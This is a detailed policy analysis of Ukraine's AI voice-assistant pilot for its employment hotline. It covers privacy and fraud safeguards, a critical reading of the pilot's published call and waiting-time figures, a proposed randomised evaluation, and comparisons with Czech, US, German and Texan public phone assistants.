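The main benefit of withholding case files from the assistant is that it protects callers. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the assistant not to read out sensitive information, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but can't disclose a file it has no connection to, however clever the caller is. The drawback is that the assistant can't resolve questions about a caller's own payment or application.

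The bar doesn't protect what callers have said. Over thousands of calls, stored transcripts and summaries become a second collection of sensitive data outside the case files. Someone who broke into the system holding them could read about callers' displacement, illness and military service without accessing any official register. The safeguards are deleting records early and restricting who can read them. The bar would also protect less if the ministry later connected the assistant to state registers.

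A fraudster could also try to deceive an operator by telling the assistant, "I'm Olena Kovalenko and I need to change my bank account," and asking to be transferred. The operator would then see that name in the summary. Operators should treat every name in a summary as unconfirmed and check identity from the beginning, even if callers have to repeat themselves.

Flooding the line takes no special skill. A program placing ten calls a minute would make 4,000 calls, as many as the hotline now gets in a month, in less than seven hours. If each call lasted three minutes, about 30 would be in progress at any time, and if the hotline could handle only 20 at once, most real callers would get a busy signal. At an assumed ten US cents a minute, the 4,000 calls would cost a manageable 1,200 dollars.

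The usual defences are limits on calls per number, on the length of each call and on total spending. Each can harm genuine callers. Several residents of a shelter may share one phone, and a caller may have good reason to hide their number. Having the assistant ask suspicious callers a simple question before continuing would be better than blocking them. An attacker can also fake phone numbers, so the employment service should agree in advance with its telephone company on whom to contact when a flood of calls begins.

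### Fraudsters with an official voice

People who get used to hearing officials speak through software, as with the minister's digital twin that Tech.eu reported on, may more easily believe a fraudster who imitates an official voice. Anyone can also call the hotline and record its voice.

On 16 September 2026, parliament passed law No. 10190 against fraudulent call centres, with 313 votes in favour. *Рада посилила відповідальність за шахрайські кол-центри* (UNN, 2026) reports that it creates new offences for fraud by electronic communication and for fraudulent organisations. *Рада ухвалила закон проти "шахрайських" кол-центрів* (РБК-Україна, 2026) adds that it toughens the penalties for stealing personal data. The law may deter some fraudsters, but it doesn't help a person decide whether the voice on the phone is genuine.

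The employment service would help people more by publishing a simple rule that the assistant only answers calls and never asks for a card number or a confirmation code. Anyone who got a call from a familiar synthetic voice offering a benefit payment would then know it was fake. If the service began calling people back, it could no longer say that the assistant only answers calls. It could instead tell people to hang up and ring the published number whenever a call seems odd, and make sure that operators can see whether the service had tried to reach them.

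## Judging the pilot by its figures

The ministry and ElevenLabs have published a handful of results from the pilot, but none of the data behind them.

| Result | Ukraine's Ministry of Economy | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the assistant handled | Nearly 2,700 | 2,698 in 80 days |
| Share of all calls | Not given | About 25% |
| Average time to answer | 18 seconds | 18 seconds, down from 30–40 |
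| Coverage outside working hours | "100%" in one place, "almost 100%" in another | Answers calls that previously went unanswered, more than 20% of the total |
| Coverage during air raid alerts | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Routine questions | About 20% "processed" in working hours | About 20% "handled end to end" |
| All calls to the contact centre | About 4,000 a month | Not given |

ElevenLabs also gives the factual error rate as below 2%. Press coverage provides no independent figures, because Delo.ua, Компьютерное Обозрение and the financial news site Finance.ua all took theirs from the ministry. Delo.ua does, however, report "over" 2,700 calls, where the ministry's English text has "nearly" 2,700.

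### Checking the call counts

If 2,698 calls were 25% of the total, the contact centre received about 10,800 calls in 80 days (2,698 / 0.25 = 10,792). That is about 135 a day, or 4,050 in a 30-day month, which matches the ministry's figure of around 4,000. Both figures may come from the same phone system, so the match isn't independent confirmation, but it makes a large error in one of them unlikely.

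About 2,160 of the 10,792 calls, or 20%, came outside working hours. If the assistant answered all of them, at most about 540 of its 2,698 calls came during working hours. That is 5% of all calls, or about 6% of the roughly 8,630 that came while the office was open. Averaged over the 80 days, that would be 27 calls a day outside working hours and fewer than seven during them.

Some of those seven calls a day came during air raid alerts, though neither party has published how many. If alerts covered 3% of working hours and people called at the usual rate, about 260 of the 540 calls would have come during alerts. The assistant would have taken the other 280, over 80 days, while operators were at their desks.

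These estimates are rough because they depend on a small difference between two rounded shares. If calls outside working hours were 24% of the total, which still fits "more than 20%", the assistant would have taken about 110 calls in working hours. If "around 25%" meant 27% and the out-of-hours share was barely above 20%, it would have taken about 700 in those hours. On any of these assumptions, the pilot was mostly a test of an out-of-hours answering service and gave little experience of the assistant working alongside operators.

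It is also unclear what "total volume" includes. The Donetsk Regional Employment Center claims that its line alone gets hundreds of calls a day, while the pilot's figures work out to 135 a day for the national contact centre. Even if the regional claim is exaggerated, the pilot's total very probably leaves out calls to regional lines. The assistant's share of all calls to the employment service would then be well below 25%.

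The figure of 2,698 is a count of calls, not people. Someone who misunderstood an answer and called back twice would add three calls to the total, so a confusing assistant could "handle" more calls than a clear one.

### What 20% of routine questions could mean

The assistant can have taken both 6% of working-hours calls and 20% of routine questions only if few calls are routine. If all 540 of its working-hours calls were routine and made up 20% of all routine calls in those hours, there would have been 2,700 routine calls, or 31% of everything that came in while the office was open. That seems low for a line that mainly gives information and advice. If 60% of working-hours calls were routine, a 20% share would be about 1,040 calls, nearly twice as many as the assistant can have taken.

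The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different periods. The ministry writes that the assistant "already processes" about 20% of routine inquiries. That may describe its work in July, while the 2,698 calls cover all 80 days. If staff gave the assistant very few daytime calls in May and more each week, its share could have reached 20% by the end, with a much lower average over the whole period.

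ElevenLabs' wording, "~20% handled end to end", could also mean 20% of only the routine questions that reached the assistant. In that case, the assistant would have failed to finish four out of five of the questions it was supposed to be good at. Nothing else in the published accounts suggests such a poor result, but they don't rule it out.

The descriptions also differ on what the assistant did with the questions. The ministry's English text uses "processes", and the Ukrainian reports use *взяв на себе* ("took on"). An assistant can take on a call and then pass it to an operator. Only ElevenLabs claims that the assistant finished these questions without an operator, and its claim doesn't show that the callers got what they needed.

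Twenty percent of the assistant's 2,698 calls is also about 540. This is a coincidence of the rounded shares, since 20% of 25% and 25% minus 20% both equal 5%. It doesn't show that the assistant finished all its working-hours calls, or that it finished only those.

A weekly count would resolve the matter if it showed how many routine questions came in during working hours, how many of them reached the assistant, and how many it finished answering.

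### Which wait fell to 18 seconds

ElevenLabs calls the 18 seconds the average "time to an answer", and the ministry calls it the "average response time". Delo.ua uses both "waiting time" and "average response time". The figure most likely measures the time until a person or a machine picks up, since few people would stay on a line where each reply took 18 seconds. Neither ElevenLabs nor the ministry specifies which calls the average covers.

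If it covers all answered calls, it hides a large difference between two groups of callers. Software can pick up almost at once. Suppose the assistant answered its quarter of the calls in 2 seconds. The average wait for the other three quarters, x, then follows from the overall average:

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × x = 18, so x ≈ 23 seconds

If the average covers only working hours, when the assistant took about 6% of calls, callers who spoke to an operator waited about 19 seconds. If it covers only the assistant's calls, it doesn't measure the wait for an operator.

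The comparison with the earlier 30–40 seconds is also weak because the two averages may cover different calls. The old average presumably left out people who rang at night, since their calls went unanswered and so had no answer time. The new one may include them because the assistant now picks up. Suppose callers who reached an operator waited 35 seconds both before and during the pilot. If the newly included calls made up a quarter of the total and were answered in 2 seconds, the average would fall to about 27 seconds (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 35), even though nobody reached an operator sooner. This effect alone could account for about half of the fall from 35 to 18 seconds.

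Callers who spoke to operators may well have waited less too, since removing even a few calls can shorten a queue noticeably. For example, with three operators, 19 calls an hour and four and a half minutes per call, the standard formula for telephone queues gives an average wait of 36 seconds. Removing 6% of the calls at random cuts it to about 29 seconds. The reduction would be larger if the assistant took the calls that arrived when every operator was busy, because those calls wait longest. The unpublished rules for dividing daytime calls therefore matter for interpreting this figure.

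An average also hides long waits. If nine callers get through in 2 seconds and the tenth waits 162, the average is 18 seconds. Many contact centres therefore report the share of calls they answer within a set time. *Статистичні дані щодо роботи Контакт-центру ДПС у січні-жовтні 2025 року*, the State Tax Service of Ukraine's contact-centre statistics for the first ten months of 2025, includes the share answered within six minutes. Six minutes would be far too lenient for the employment hotline, which could instead publish the share answered within 30 seconds, separately for the assistant and for operators.

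A caller whose payment is missing is still waiting until a human operator can open the case file. If the assistant picks up in 2 seconds, talks to the caller for a minute and then transfers the call, the recorded time to answer is 2 seconds, but the caller has waited more than a minute for the operator. An assistant that answers first can therefore improve the published average time to answer while making these callers wait longer.

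### Comparing before and after

The pilot had no control group of comparable callers who reached the hotline during the same weeks without the assistant. ElevenLabs instead compares the pilot with an earlier period but doesn't give that period's dates.

Other things may have changed between the two periods. The pilot probably ran from early May to late July, and the questions people bring to an employment service in summer may differ from those in winter. The contact centre may have hired operators or lost some. Компьютерное Обозрение reported the presentation of Obrii on 9 June, midway through that probable pilot period, and publicity for a new labour-market system could have brought in more calls or sent some people online instead. Any of these could have raised or lowered the average wait.

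The ministry could strengthen the comparison with weekly wait times, which it should already have. If the average wait had stayed between 30 and 40 seconds every week for a year and then dropped in the week the assistant started, chance or the season would be unlikely to explain the drop. A slow decline that began in March would suggest another cause.

The pilot's strongest result is that the assistant picked up some 2,160 calls outside working hours. This result does not need a control group, because such calls went unanswered before the pilot and there is no reason to think that anyone would have started answering them in May without the assistant. The same reasoning applies to calls during alerts, although their number is unknown. The after-hours service is a real gain for someone who can only call after work and wants to know which documents to bring.

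The size of the gain is less certain. Some night callers would have called again the next morning and got the same answer, so the assistant saved them a few hours. A recorded message could also have achieved 100% coverage if coverage means only that every call is picked up. The assistant's advantage over a recording is the answers it gives, and the parties have published very little about what callers did with those answers.

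In ElevenLabs' case study, Tsybort concludes that the pilot "has already shown that this approach works". That is fair if it means that the phone line stayed open. Zhovtiak goes further and lists "more targeted resolution of their questions" among the results for citizens, but neither party has published a figure for this.

### Missing measures

The ministry had not published its promised evaluation by early December 2026, and the public figures were still those from the launch. The ministry and the employment service are due to hold a forum in Kyiv on 8 December about the labour market in 2026 and plans for 2027, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy. The forum would be a natural occasion to present the evaluation.

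An evaluation should begin with how many callers' problems the assistant solved. Counting calls "handled end to end" is a poor substitute. If 100 calls ended without an operator, but 15 callers hung up in frustration, 20 rang again within a week about the same thing and five went to their local centre to ask in person, at most 60 got what they needed. All 100 calls would still count as handled end to end.

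Phone systems can record much of this routinely. For phone assistants on its platform, Google Cloud counts calls passed to a person, calls that users abandoned and sessions they restarted. It treats a call as "contained" only if none of these happened. ElevenLabs' *Experiments*, a guide to testing changes on live calls, also lists satisfaction, handling time and cost per resolution among the outcomes that customers can measure. If the employment service has been collecting such data, publishing it would take little work.

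A count of repeat calls can include people who ring back about a different matter, and it misses failures where the caller gives up on the hotline and rings a regional centre, because those calls aren't in the hotline's own records. Hang-ups are also ambiguous, since a caller who leaves after hearing the opening hours may be satisfied, so it helps to know at what point in the call people hang up.

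The parties have published no satisfaction scores either. A survey at the end of the call would be cheap, but it would miss everyone who had already hung up, probably the least satisfied callers. Phoning a random sample of all callers a few days later would reach some of those who hung up. By then, callers would also know whether the employment service had accepted the documents the assistant told them to bring.

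Overall results can hide a group of callers for whom the assistant works badly. People over 55 may speak differently to a machine or ask for a person sooner. Neither party has explained what happens when a caller speaks Russian, or how often Russian speakers got a usable answer. A follow-up survey could ask callers their age group and the language they used, which would be more reliable than having software guess from their voices. It would need enough people from each group to give a precise estimate. If 35 of 50 older callers said the assistant had solved their problem, the observed rate would be 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from 56% to 81%.

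The pilot's figures do not include cost. A full cost would cover the price per minute and the time staff spend updating the approved texts, checking calls and repairing faults. The pilot's traffic is about 1,000 assistant calls a month. If the assistant cost a hypothetical 3,000 dollars a month, including staff time, each solved problem would cost 5 dollars if it solved 600 callers' problems, or 15 dollars if it solved 200. To judge whether that is good value, the ministry would need to know the cost per problem solved by operators.

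### A fair test during working hours

The employment service could test whether the assistant serves callers as well as operators do by assigning daytime calls at random. For half of them, the assistant would answer first and transfer the caller to an operator on request or when it couldn't help. The rest would go straight to the operators' queue. With enough calls, the two groups would have about the same mix of questions, ages and accents, so a clear difference in results would very probably come from the assistant.

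The telephone system has to split the calls before the assistant or an operator answers. ElevenLabs' testing tool divides calls between versions of an assistant, for example with two different greetings, and can't by itself compare the assistant with an operator. Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* describes a suitable arrangement for Google's phone platform. All calls enter a queue that has no assistant, and this queue distributes them by percentage among other queues, one of which is the control group. The Ukrainian contact centre would need an equivalent rule in its own system.

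Several details decide whether the test is fair:

- The system should assign phone numbers rather than individual calls, so that someone who rings three times stays in the same group.
- Staff should count each caller in the group they started in, even after a transfer. If they moved transferred callers to the operators' group, the assistant would keep the easy calls and look better than it is.
- The ministry should choose the main outcome in advance. A good one would be the share of callers who report a week later that their problem is solved, checked against the case file where they agree to it.

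The hotline has enough calls for this. Suppose operators solve 70% of callers' problems and the ministry wants to detect a drop to 65% with the assistant. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, the number of survey responses needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The service would need about 2,740 responses across both groups. If half the people surveyed respond, it would have to survey about 5,500 callers. The pilot averaged 108 working-hours calls a day over the whole week, so reaching that many callers would take about 51 days, or somewhat longer once repeat callers are excluded. The service would need only about 710 responses to detect a drop of ten points, and it could collect those in two weeks.

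ElevenLabs advises customers to begin an experiment with 5–10% of their traffic. That share is sensible for a few days, to catch serious faults, but on this hotline 10% is only about 11 daytime calls a day. At that rate, the group using the assistant would need more than eight months to reach 1,370 responses.

Randomly assigning callers would understate how much the assistant reduces waiting times, because both groups depend on the same operators. When the assistant finishes a call, the queue gets shorter for everyone, including the control group. To measure the effect on waiting times, the employment service could instead randomly assign whole days to have the assistant on or off during working hours, and compare how long callers wait for an operator.

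The service could compare the assistant with a recorded message that offers a callback the next morning, since leaving night calls unanswered for the sake of a control group would be hard to justify. If callers solved their problems about as often with the message, the service could handle night calls with a much simpler system.

The results would interest other employment services. Schnitzer and Honorati (2025) report in *Data and AI solutions for Public Employment Services*, a World Bank presentation, that half the public employment agencies in the mostly rich countries of the OECD have introduced AI tools. They call the evidence on such tools "scant and mixed".

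## Comparing it with phone assistants at other public agencies

The closest match to Ukraine's hotline is in the Czech Republic, where ElevenLabs supplies AI agents for the national phone lines on benefits and employment. By the company's account, the agents take about 5,000 calls a day and resolve about 85% of them independently, and the lines now answer nearly all calls, up from about 60%. That 85% and the Ukrainian assistant's 20% of routine questions measure different things, so the lower figure is not evidence that the Ukrainian assistant has failed.

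### The Czech Labour Office's own figures

The Labour Office of the Czech Republic, which pays social benefits and helps people find work, uses an AI assistant named Eva to answer calls to its contact centre. Kantorová and Koudele said in a February 2026 presentation that Eva handles 4,342 enquiries a day, or 6,008 on "long days", probably the weekdays when the offices stay open later, and that the centre has handled a peak of about 12,000 calls in one day. Eva also answers questions on the office's website, and it is unclear whether the 4,342 includes those.

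On these figures, Eva has about as many conversations in a day as the Ukrainian contact centre gets calls in a month. This is partly because the Labour Office's work is broader, since it also pays benefits to low-income families. Kantorová and Koudele list a new benefit, complaints and an uneven flow of calls through the day among the reasons people needed to contact the office more.

The presentation came from the Labour Office and Microsoft, which provided experts for the project and reduced its financial risk. The presentation doesn't mention ElevenLabs, but Eva is probably the system ElevenLabs describes, because the task is the same and the daily numbers are close. Microsoft could be supplying the computing and ElevenLabs the voice. As in Ukraine, the figures come from the agency and its suppliers.

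The figure "90% of calls" for AI on one slide could mean that Eva answers 90% of calls or that it finishes them. If it means answering, and Eva resolves 85% of the calls it answers, about 77% of all calls end without an operator (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765). This is a rough estimate because the two percentages come from different sources and may cover different months.

The large rise in the answer rate, from 60% to nearly all calls, measures calls rather than people. Suppose 1,000 people phoned when only 60% of calls were answered, and each redialled until somebody picked up. They would make about 1,670 calls (1,000 / 0.6). If every call were answered, they would make 1,000. The answer rate would rise by 40 percentage points and callers would be spared the redialling, but no additional person would get through. In reality some people give up, so answering more calls also increases the number of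 people who get through.

The Czech project also went through more stages than anyone has described for the Ukrainian one. It began with a chatbot assisted by humans, followed by a chatbot working alone. The phone assistant came next, along with a way to collect feedback, and after that the chatbot and the phone assistant both worked on their own. Starting with text lets staff correct weak answers before speech recognition adds its own errors.

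Kantorová and Koudele's advice to other agencies is mostly about the texts the assistant uses. They recommend that the knowledge base cover callers' questions as well as the law and the office's procedures, and that someone rewrite official wording in plain language. They also suggest using complaints, press work and the reasons operators record at the end of calls to predict new topics. An employment service could do all of this before choosing a supplier.

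### Answered calls and late payments

It isn't clear whether Eva can access personal records. For questions about an individual case, Kantorová and Koudele propose an "authenticated bot" that would check who is calling, but it's uncertain whether callers could use one by February 2026. The presentation invited its audience to phone Eva and ask, "When will the money reach my account?" Without the case file, Eva could only explain when payments normally go out or where to look up an application. If ElevenLabs counts such a call as resolved, the 85% includes people who still don't know when they will be paid.

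In autumn 2026 many Czech families had reason to ask that question. The new benefit, nicknamed the *superdávka*, replaced four older ones and went to about 300,000 families. Its rules changed in October, and the offices fell behind in recalculating it. Vlková's *Slíbená pomoc se mění v krizi* (2026) reported that thousands of families risked going weeks without money and could lose their homes. Charities also complained that the offices kept asking for documents they already had, according to Novinky's *Opakované dokládání dokumentů a zpoždění při přepočtu* (2026).

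These complaints are about the processing of applications, which a phone assistant can't speed up. A mother whose benefit is late could reach Eva immediately and hear a correct explanation of the new rules, but she would still be waiting for the money she needs to pay the rent.

Czech state auditors found a similar problem with the Labour Office's online applications. The Supreme Audit Office's *Digitalisation at the Labour Office has increased client comfort* (2025) reports that the online system, Jenda, was more convenient for applicants but did not speed up employees' work. Online applications contained five times as many errors as those submitted in person, and correcting them took time that staff could have spent on people struggling to find work. The audit covered online forms, so it isn't evidence about Eva. But Eva sends callers to online applications, and the employment service could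 check whether those callers make more mistakes than people who apply at an office.

### The American dispute over waiting times

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has a far larger phone line. It received 93.5 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The agency added a conversational AI chatbot to the line along with a new phone platform. Outside the Czech Republic and Ukraine, this line provides the most detailed evidence on how agencies count calls to such lines.

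In the summer of 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) stopped publishing several of its telephone measures, including how long people waited for a callback. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agency's inspector general for an audit. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics*, 2025).

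The agency welcomed the audit in its press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), but Warren said it showed that people waited more than three times as long as the agency's head had claimed, as quoted in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). For June 2025, the agency's average wait was 13.3 minutes, the auditors' average for people who stayed on hold was 64.5 minutes, and Warren's staff had measured an hour and 45 minutes in their own test calls.

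The agency's main measure, the "average speed of answer", explains most of the gap. When the expected wait is over five minutes, the system offers to call people back. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal 2025, employees spoke to 23.8 million callers through callbacks and to 9.3 million who had stayed on hold. Nextgov gives the average hold for the second group as 59 minutes. Counting every callback as zero gives:

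(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

This is close to the published average of about 15 minutes. People who took a callback actually waited 108.6 minutes on average, and if those waits counted in full, the average would be about 95 minutes:

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

Waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than staying on hold for an hour, so the second average overstates the burden. But a caller who heard "15 minutes" would not expect to talk to an employee an hour and a half later.

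The average also leaves out callers who never got through. About 25 million calls ended without service, and the monthly average wait before people gave up ranged from 22 to 38 minutes. Some of these callers hadn't given up but were waiting for a callback. If employees don't get to a callback by the end of the day, the agency cancels it instead of moving it to the next day, and counts the call as abandoned. A Ukrainian callback service for night callers would need a better rule, and the employment service would have to publish how many callbacks it failed to make.

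Government Executive (2025) reported in August that some officials feared the agency had begun measuring the time until a caller reached the chatbot. The auditors, however, define the measure as the wait for an employee. The Ukrainian average of 18 seconds has no such definition, so it would be wrong to compare it with the 15 minutes and conclude that the Ukrainian service is fifty times faster.

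The chatbot also can't explain all of the drop in waiting times. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phone line each day, and the average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The number of callers served rose that month, so lower demand doesn't explain the drop. Earlier in the year, the average wait had fallen from 29.7 minutes in January to 11.6 in May, even though the line was losing staff. By then a surge of calls, which the agency attributed to a new law on benefits, had mostly passed. The auditors credit both the new platform and the extra staff for the shorter waits, but they don't separate their effects.

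The agency has since reported an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, with routing software and voice recognition handling 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The December 2025 audit doesn't cover these figures.

### What "handled by automation" includes

For fiscal 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reported that automation handled 37% of calls and employees handled 35%, while callers abandoned 25% and 3% got a busy signal. The 37% covers all self-service on the phone line, including older functions such as ordering a replacement Medicare card or checking the status of a claim. The SSA Office of the Inspector General gives no separate total for calls handled by the AI chatbot, which answers 74 frequently asked questions.

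The automated share is much higher if callers who got no service are left out. Automation served 34.7 million callers, which is 37% of the 93.5 million calls received but 51% of the 67.8 million callers who got any service. AARP, an American organisation for older people, writes that self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025. In the audit, 5.1 million is the number of callers served that month, so this 31% share excludes everyone who hung up or got a busy signal.

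Until the agency corrected its method in April 2025, its system recorded each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location was counted twice. The auditors consider the figures accurate from May. Automated calls averaged almost 2.9 million a month over the year, well above September's 1.6 million. Some of that difference may come from the counting error, though far more people also phoned early in the year.

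The Ukrainian ministry's figure could involve a similar mix-up, since it is a share of "routine questions". A caller might ask which documents to bring, how long registration takes and when payments start. If the assistant answers two of these questions and an operator answers the third, the assistant has answered two-thirds of the questions without completing the call.

The American callers counted as "handled" if they used self-service and the system did not pass them to an employee, so they may not have got what they wanted either. A call counts as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task, which happened 3.8 million times from May to September 2025. A person who got one useless answer and then hung up would apparently count as handled.

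The agency asks callers whether it solved their problem, and 87% of those who answered said it had done so on the first contact. But it surveys only people who spoke to an employee, which leaves out those who dealt only with the automated system, whose answers would be the most useful for judging the chatbot. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but few frustrated callers are likely to do so.

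The auditors checked whether the agency had counted its calls correctly, but not whether the chatbot's answers were right. Even so, Americans know far more about their agency's phone line than Ukrainians or Czechs do about theirs, because an outside body had access to the data and published the definitions.

### A German pension insurer and a Texas city

Some agencies give an assistant a smaller part of the work. Deutsche Rentenversicherung Hessen, a German pension insurer with about 4.2 million insured people and 584,000 pensioners, uses a voicebot from Deutsche Telekom. According to the supplier, the voicebot relieves employees of routine inquiries and does "prequalification", finding out what a caller needs before an employee takes over. If the insurer measured success only by calls finished without an employee, it would count the prequalified calls as failures. The same measure could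 undervalue the Ukrainian assistant, whose summaries for operators may save time on calls it doesn't finish.

The city of Midland, Texas, has an agent called Jacky, also from ElevenLabs, which takes overflow calls and replaces voicemail. An overflow agent's share of all calls depends heavily on how many employees are at work. If two people are out sick, the agent takes more calls that day even though it hasn't improved.

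### An experiment with job interviews

None of these agencies seems to have compared its assistant with its employees by assigning callers at random. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) made this kind of comparison for job interviews in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent interviewed the second, and the third could choose between them. In every group, human recruiters then decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standardised test.

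The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days than the same number of interviews by humans. Professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to produce worse results. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. The transcripts show that the AI drew more information relevant to hiring out of the applicants, which may explain the better results.

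This is strong evidence that a voice agent can hold a structured phone conversation that people accept. But in an interview the AI asks the questions and the applicant already knows the answers, so the AI doesn't have to get legal rules right, as it would on a benefits call. A recruiter also reviews the interview before anyone acts on it, whereas a hotline caller who hears the wrong deadline may act on it the same day without anyone having checked it.

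The 78% figure is also hard to apply to the hotline. An applicant may choose the AI to finish the interview sooner, but a caller whose benefit is missing would gain nothing from an assistant that can't look up the payment.

The most useful part of the experiment for a public agency is that it measured what happened weeks later. An employment hotline could similarly check whether callers who asked how to register had done so within a month.

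### Why 20% and 85% cannot be ranked

| System | Published result | Share of what | Can it see personal records? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, employment hotline | About 20% "handled end to end" | Routine questions, in working hours according to the ministry | No | None published |
| Czech hotlines, according to ElevenLabs | About 85% "resolved" | Apparently the calls the agents take | Unclear | None published |
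| Czech Labour Office, according to Kantorová and Koudele | 90% "AI" | Probably all calls | Unclear | None published |
| US Social Security line, fiscal 2025 | 37% "handled by automation" | All calls received | Some automated services can | Yes, of the counts but not the answers |

The Ukrainian figure is based on the narrowest set of calls, because it leaves out nights, weekends and every question that isn't routine. The Czech 85% apparently covers everything the agents take at any hour. Opening hours alone can change such a percentage a lot, because an assistant can't transfer a caller when no operator is at work.

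The Ukrainian assistant could score 20% or 90% for the same answers, depending on how "resolved" is defined. Of the 2,698 calls that ElevenLabs counted, about 2,160, or 80%, probably came outside working hours. If "resolved" means only that no operator took over, the assistant resolved all of those, including the ones in which it told people to call back in the morning. If it also finished half of the remaining 540 or so, its rate would be about 90%, higher than the Czech one.

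The order reverses again when all calls to the contact centre are counted. Even at that 90%, the Ukrainian assistant would have finished about 23% of them, compared with perhaps 77% in the Czech Republic. Most of this gap comes from the share of calls each agency gives its assistant, so it is a poor measure of how well either assistant answers them.

Differences in access to records make a fair comparison even harder. If the Czech assistant can open case files, which the Ukrainian one can't, its higher rate is partly due to a decision about data protection.

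ElevenLabs is well placed to publish a fair comparison because it supplies both countries. It could choose one question that callers ask in both, such as how to register as unemployed, and count only calls made during working hours, when operators are available in both countries. It would then report, for each country, the share of callers who got a correct answer and did not call again about the same matter within a week.

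## Planning for 80,000 calls a month

The employment hotline gets about 4,000 calls a month. Tsybort called growth to 80,000 the "next step" but gave no date. Delo.ua quotes him in Ukrainian using *звернення*, a word for enquiries made to a public body, so he very probably meant incoming calls. He also seems to have meant all calls to the contact centre, since the assistant answers only about 1,000 of the current 4,000.

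The State Tax Service of Ukraine already handles a similar volume, with about 78,000 calls a month in 2025. But taxes affect most working adults and every business, while the employment service had some 640,000 users that year. Its hotline now gets roughly one call a year for every 13 users. At 80,000 calls a month, it would get 960,000 a year, or three for every two users. The service is unlikely to reach that number unless many people who don't use it today also call.

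ElevenLabs attributes the expected growth to a "proactive model", in which the state approaches people before they ask for help. The employment service also wants to deliver services by phone, so people would call to use them as well as to ask about them. Some of the growth could be existing calls moved from regional employment centres to the national line. Neither ElevenLabs nor the employment service has published a forecast that separates these sources.

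### Obrii and the people it should reach

Obrii ("horizon") is the digital system behind the proactive model. It combines data on vacancies, training and workers that were previously kept in separate registers. Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said in Komersant Ukrainian's *Government launches “Horizon”* that the system will automatically identify people who have lost their jobs and match them with vacancies.

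The hotline's target group is much larger than the registered unemployed. The ministry counts 12.5 million economically inactive Ukrainians, including veterans, displaced people, people with disabilities, young people, women with children and people over 50. If one in 13 of them called once a year, the hotline would reach 80,000 calls a month.

In June 2026 Oleksii Sobolev, then economy minister, expected Obrii to bring 4.5 million people into the labour market by 2030, but the ministry later lowered this forecast to 2 million, according to Економічна правда's *"Обрій" за мільйони доларів* (2026). Твоє місто's *Робота для молоді, людей 50+ та батьків* (2026) repeated the lower number in September. The published accounts don't show whether the ministry based its figure of 80,000 calls a month on the old forecast or the new one.

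One of the first two Obrii services lets people apply for a state grant to train in a priority occupation or have a qualification confirmed. The other lets them end their employment with a company in occupied territory without going to court. Thousands of Ukrainians were still formally employed by such companies, so they could not look for another job or receive unemployment benefit. Now they apply in Diia, and the system checks the employer's address, records the date of dismissal and updates the state registers, as Компьютерное Обозрение explains. Ukraine's Ministry of Economy has since announced that this service is live and also covers areas of active fighting.

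Both services will produce calls. For example, someone whose employer moved from Melitopol to Kyiv may not know which address the system will check. The assistant could answer that question from a good text.

The rollout runs through 2026 and 2027 under a two-year pilot approved by the cabinet (dev.ua, *The government launches digital employment through "Diya" and ASCs*). The ministry plans a register of people able to work, electronic hiring, and AI that suggests vacancies and courses. It also plans to register unemployed people and award benefits through Obrii. Registration and benefits matter most to the hotline, because people will call when an application or payment goes wrong.

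Foreign donors pay for much of the work. The main development money comes through the Partnership Fund for a Resilient Ukraine, which the United Kingdom and six other countries finance. Google added a $5 million grant, announced on 25 June 2026 at the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Gdańsk. According to Економічна правда's *Google виділить 5 мільйонів доларів на розвиток цифрової екосистеми ринку праці "Обрій"*, the grant will pay for skills assessment, matching, user profiles, electronic hiring and labour-market forecasts, but the article doesn't list the hotline.

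The ministry also has more control over Obrii's technical foundation than over the assistant's. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Технологічну основу екосистеми ринку праці Обрій створили в компанії Kitsoft* (2026) reports that Kitsoft, the software company that built Obrii's foundation, handed the system over and trained the client's specialists to use it. ElevenLabs still runs the platform the assistant depends on.

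Oleksii Miroshnychenko, president of the Confederation of Employers of Ukraine, objects to Obrii's basic idea. In dev.ua's *The new system can become a whip to force people to work*, he warns that the state could use a system combining employment and pension data to pressure people who don't work. The title of a dev.ua interview gives Tsybort's position as *I am against 'digital concentration camps', but for open data*.

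The dispute matters for the hotline because an unexpected message from the state can frighten people. A man of military age who gets a job offer he never asked for may wonder who else has his details. If he calls, he will want to know what the state has recorded about him and whether he can refuse the offer. An operator with access to his file would have to answer the first question.

### The employment service's strategy to 2030

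On 1 December 2026 the board of Ukraine's unemployment insurance fund approved a development strategy for the State Employment Service. The service and the consulting firm Korn Ferry wrote it with support from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. It is separate from the national Employment Strategy to 2030, which the ministry presented a year earlier, according to BRDO's *The Ministry of Economy Presented the Employment Strategy 2030* (2025).

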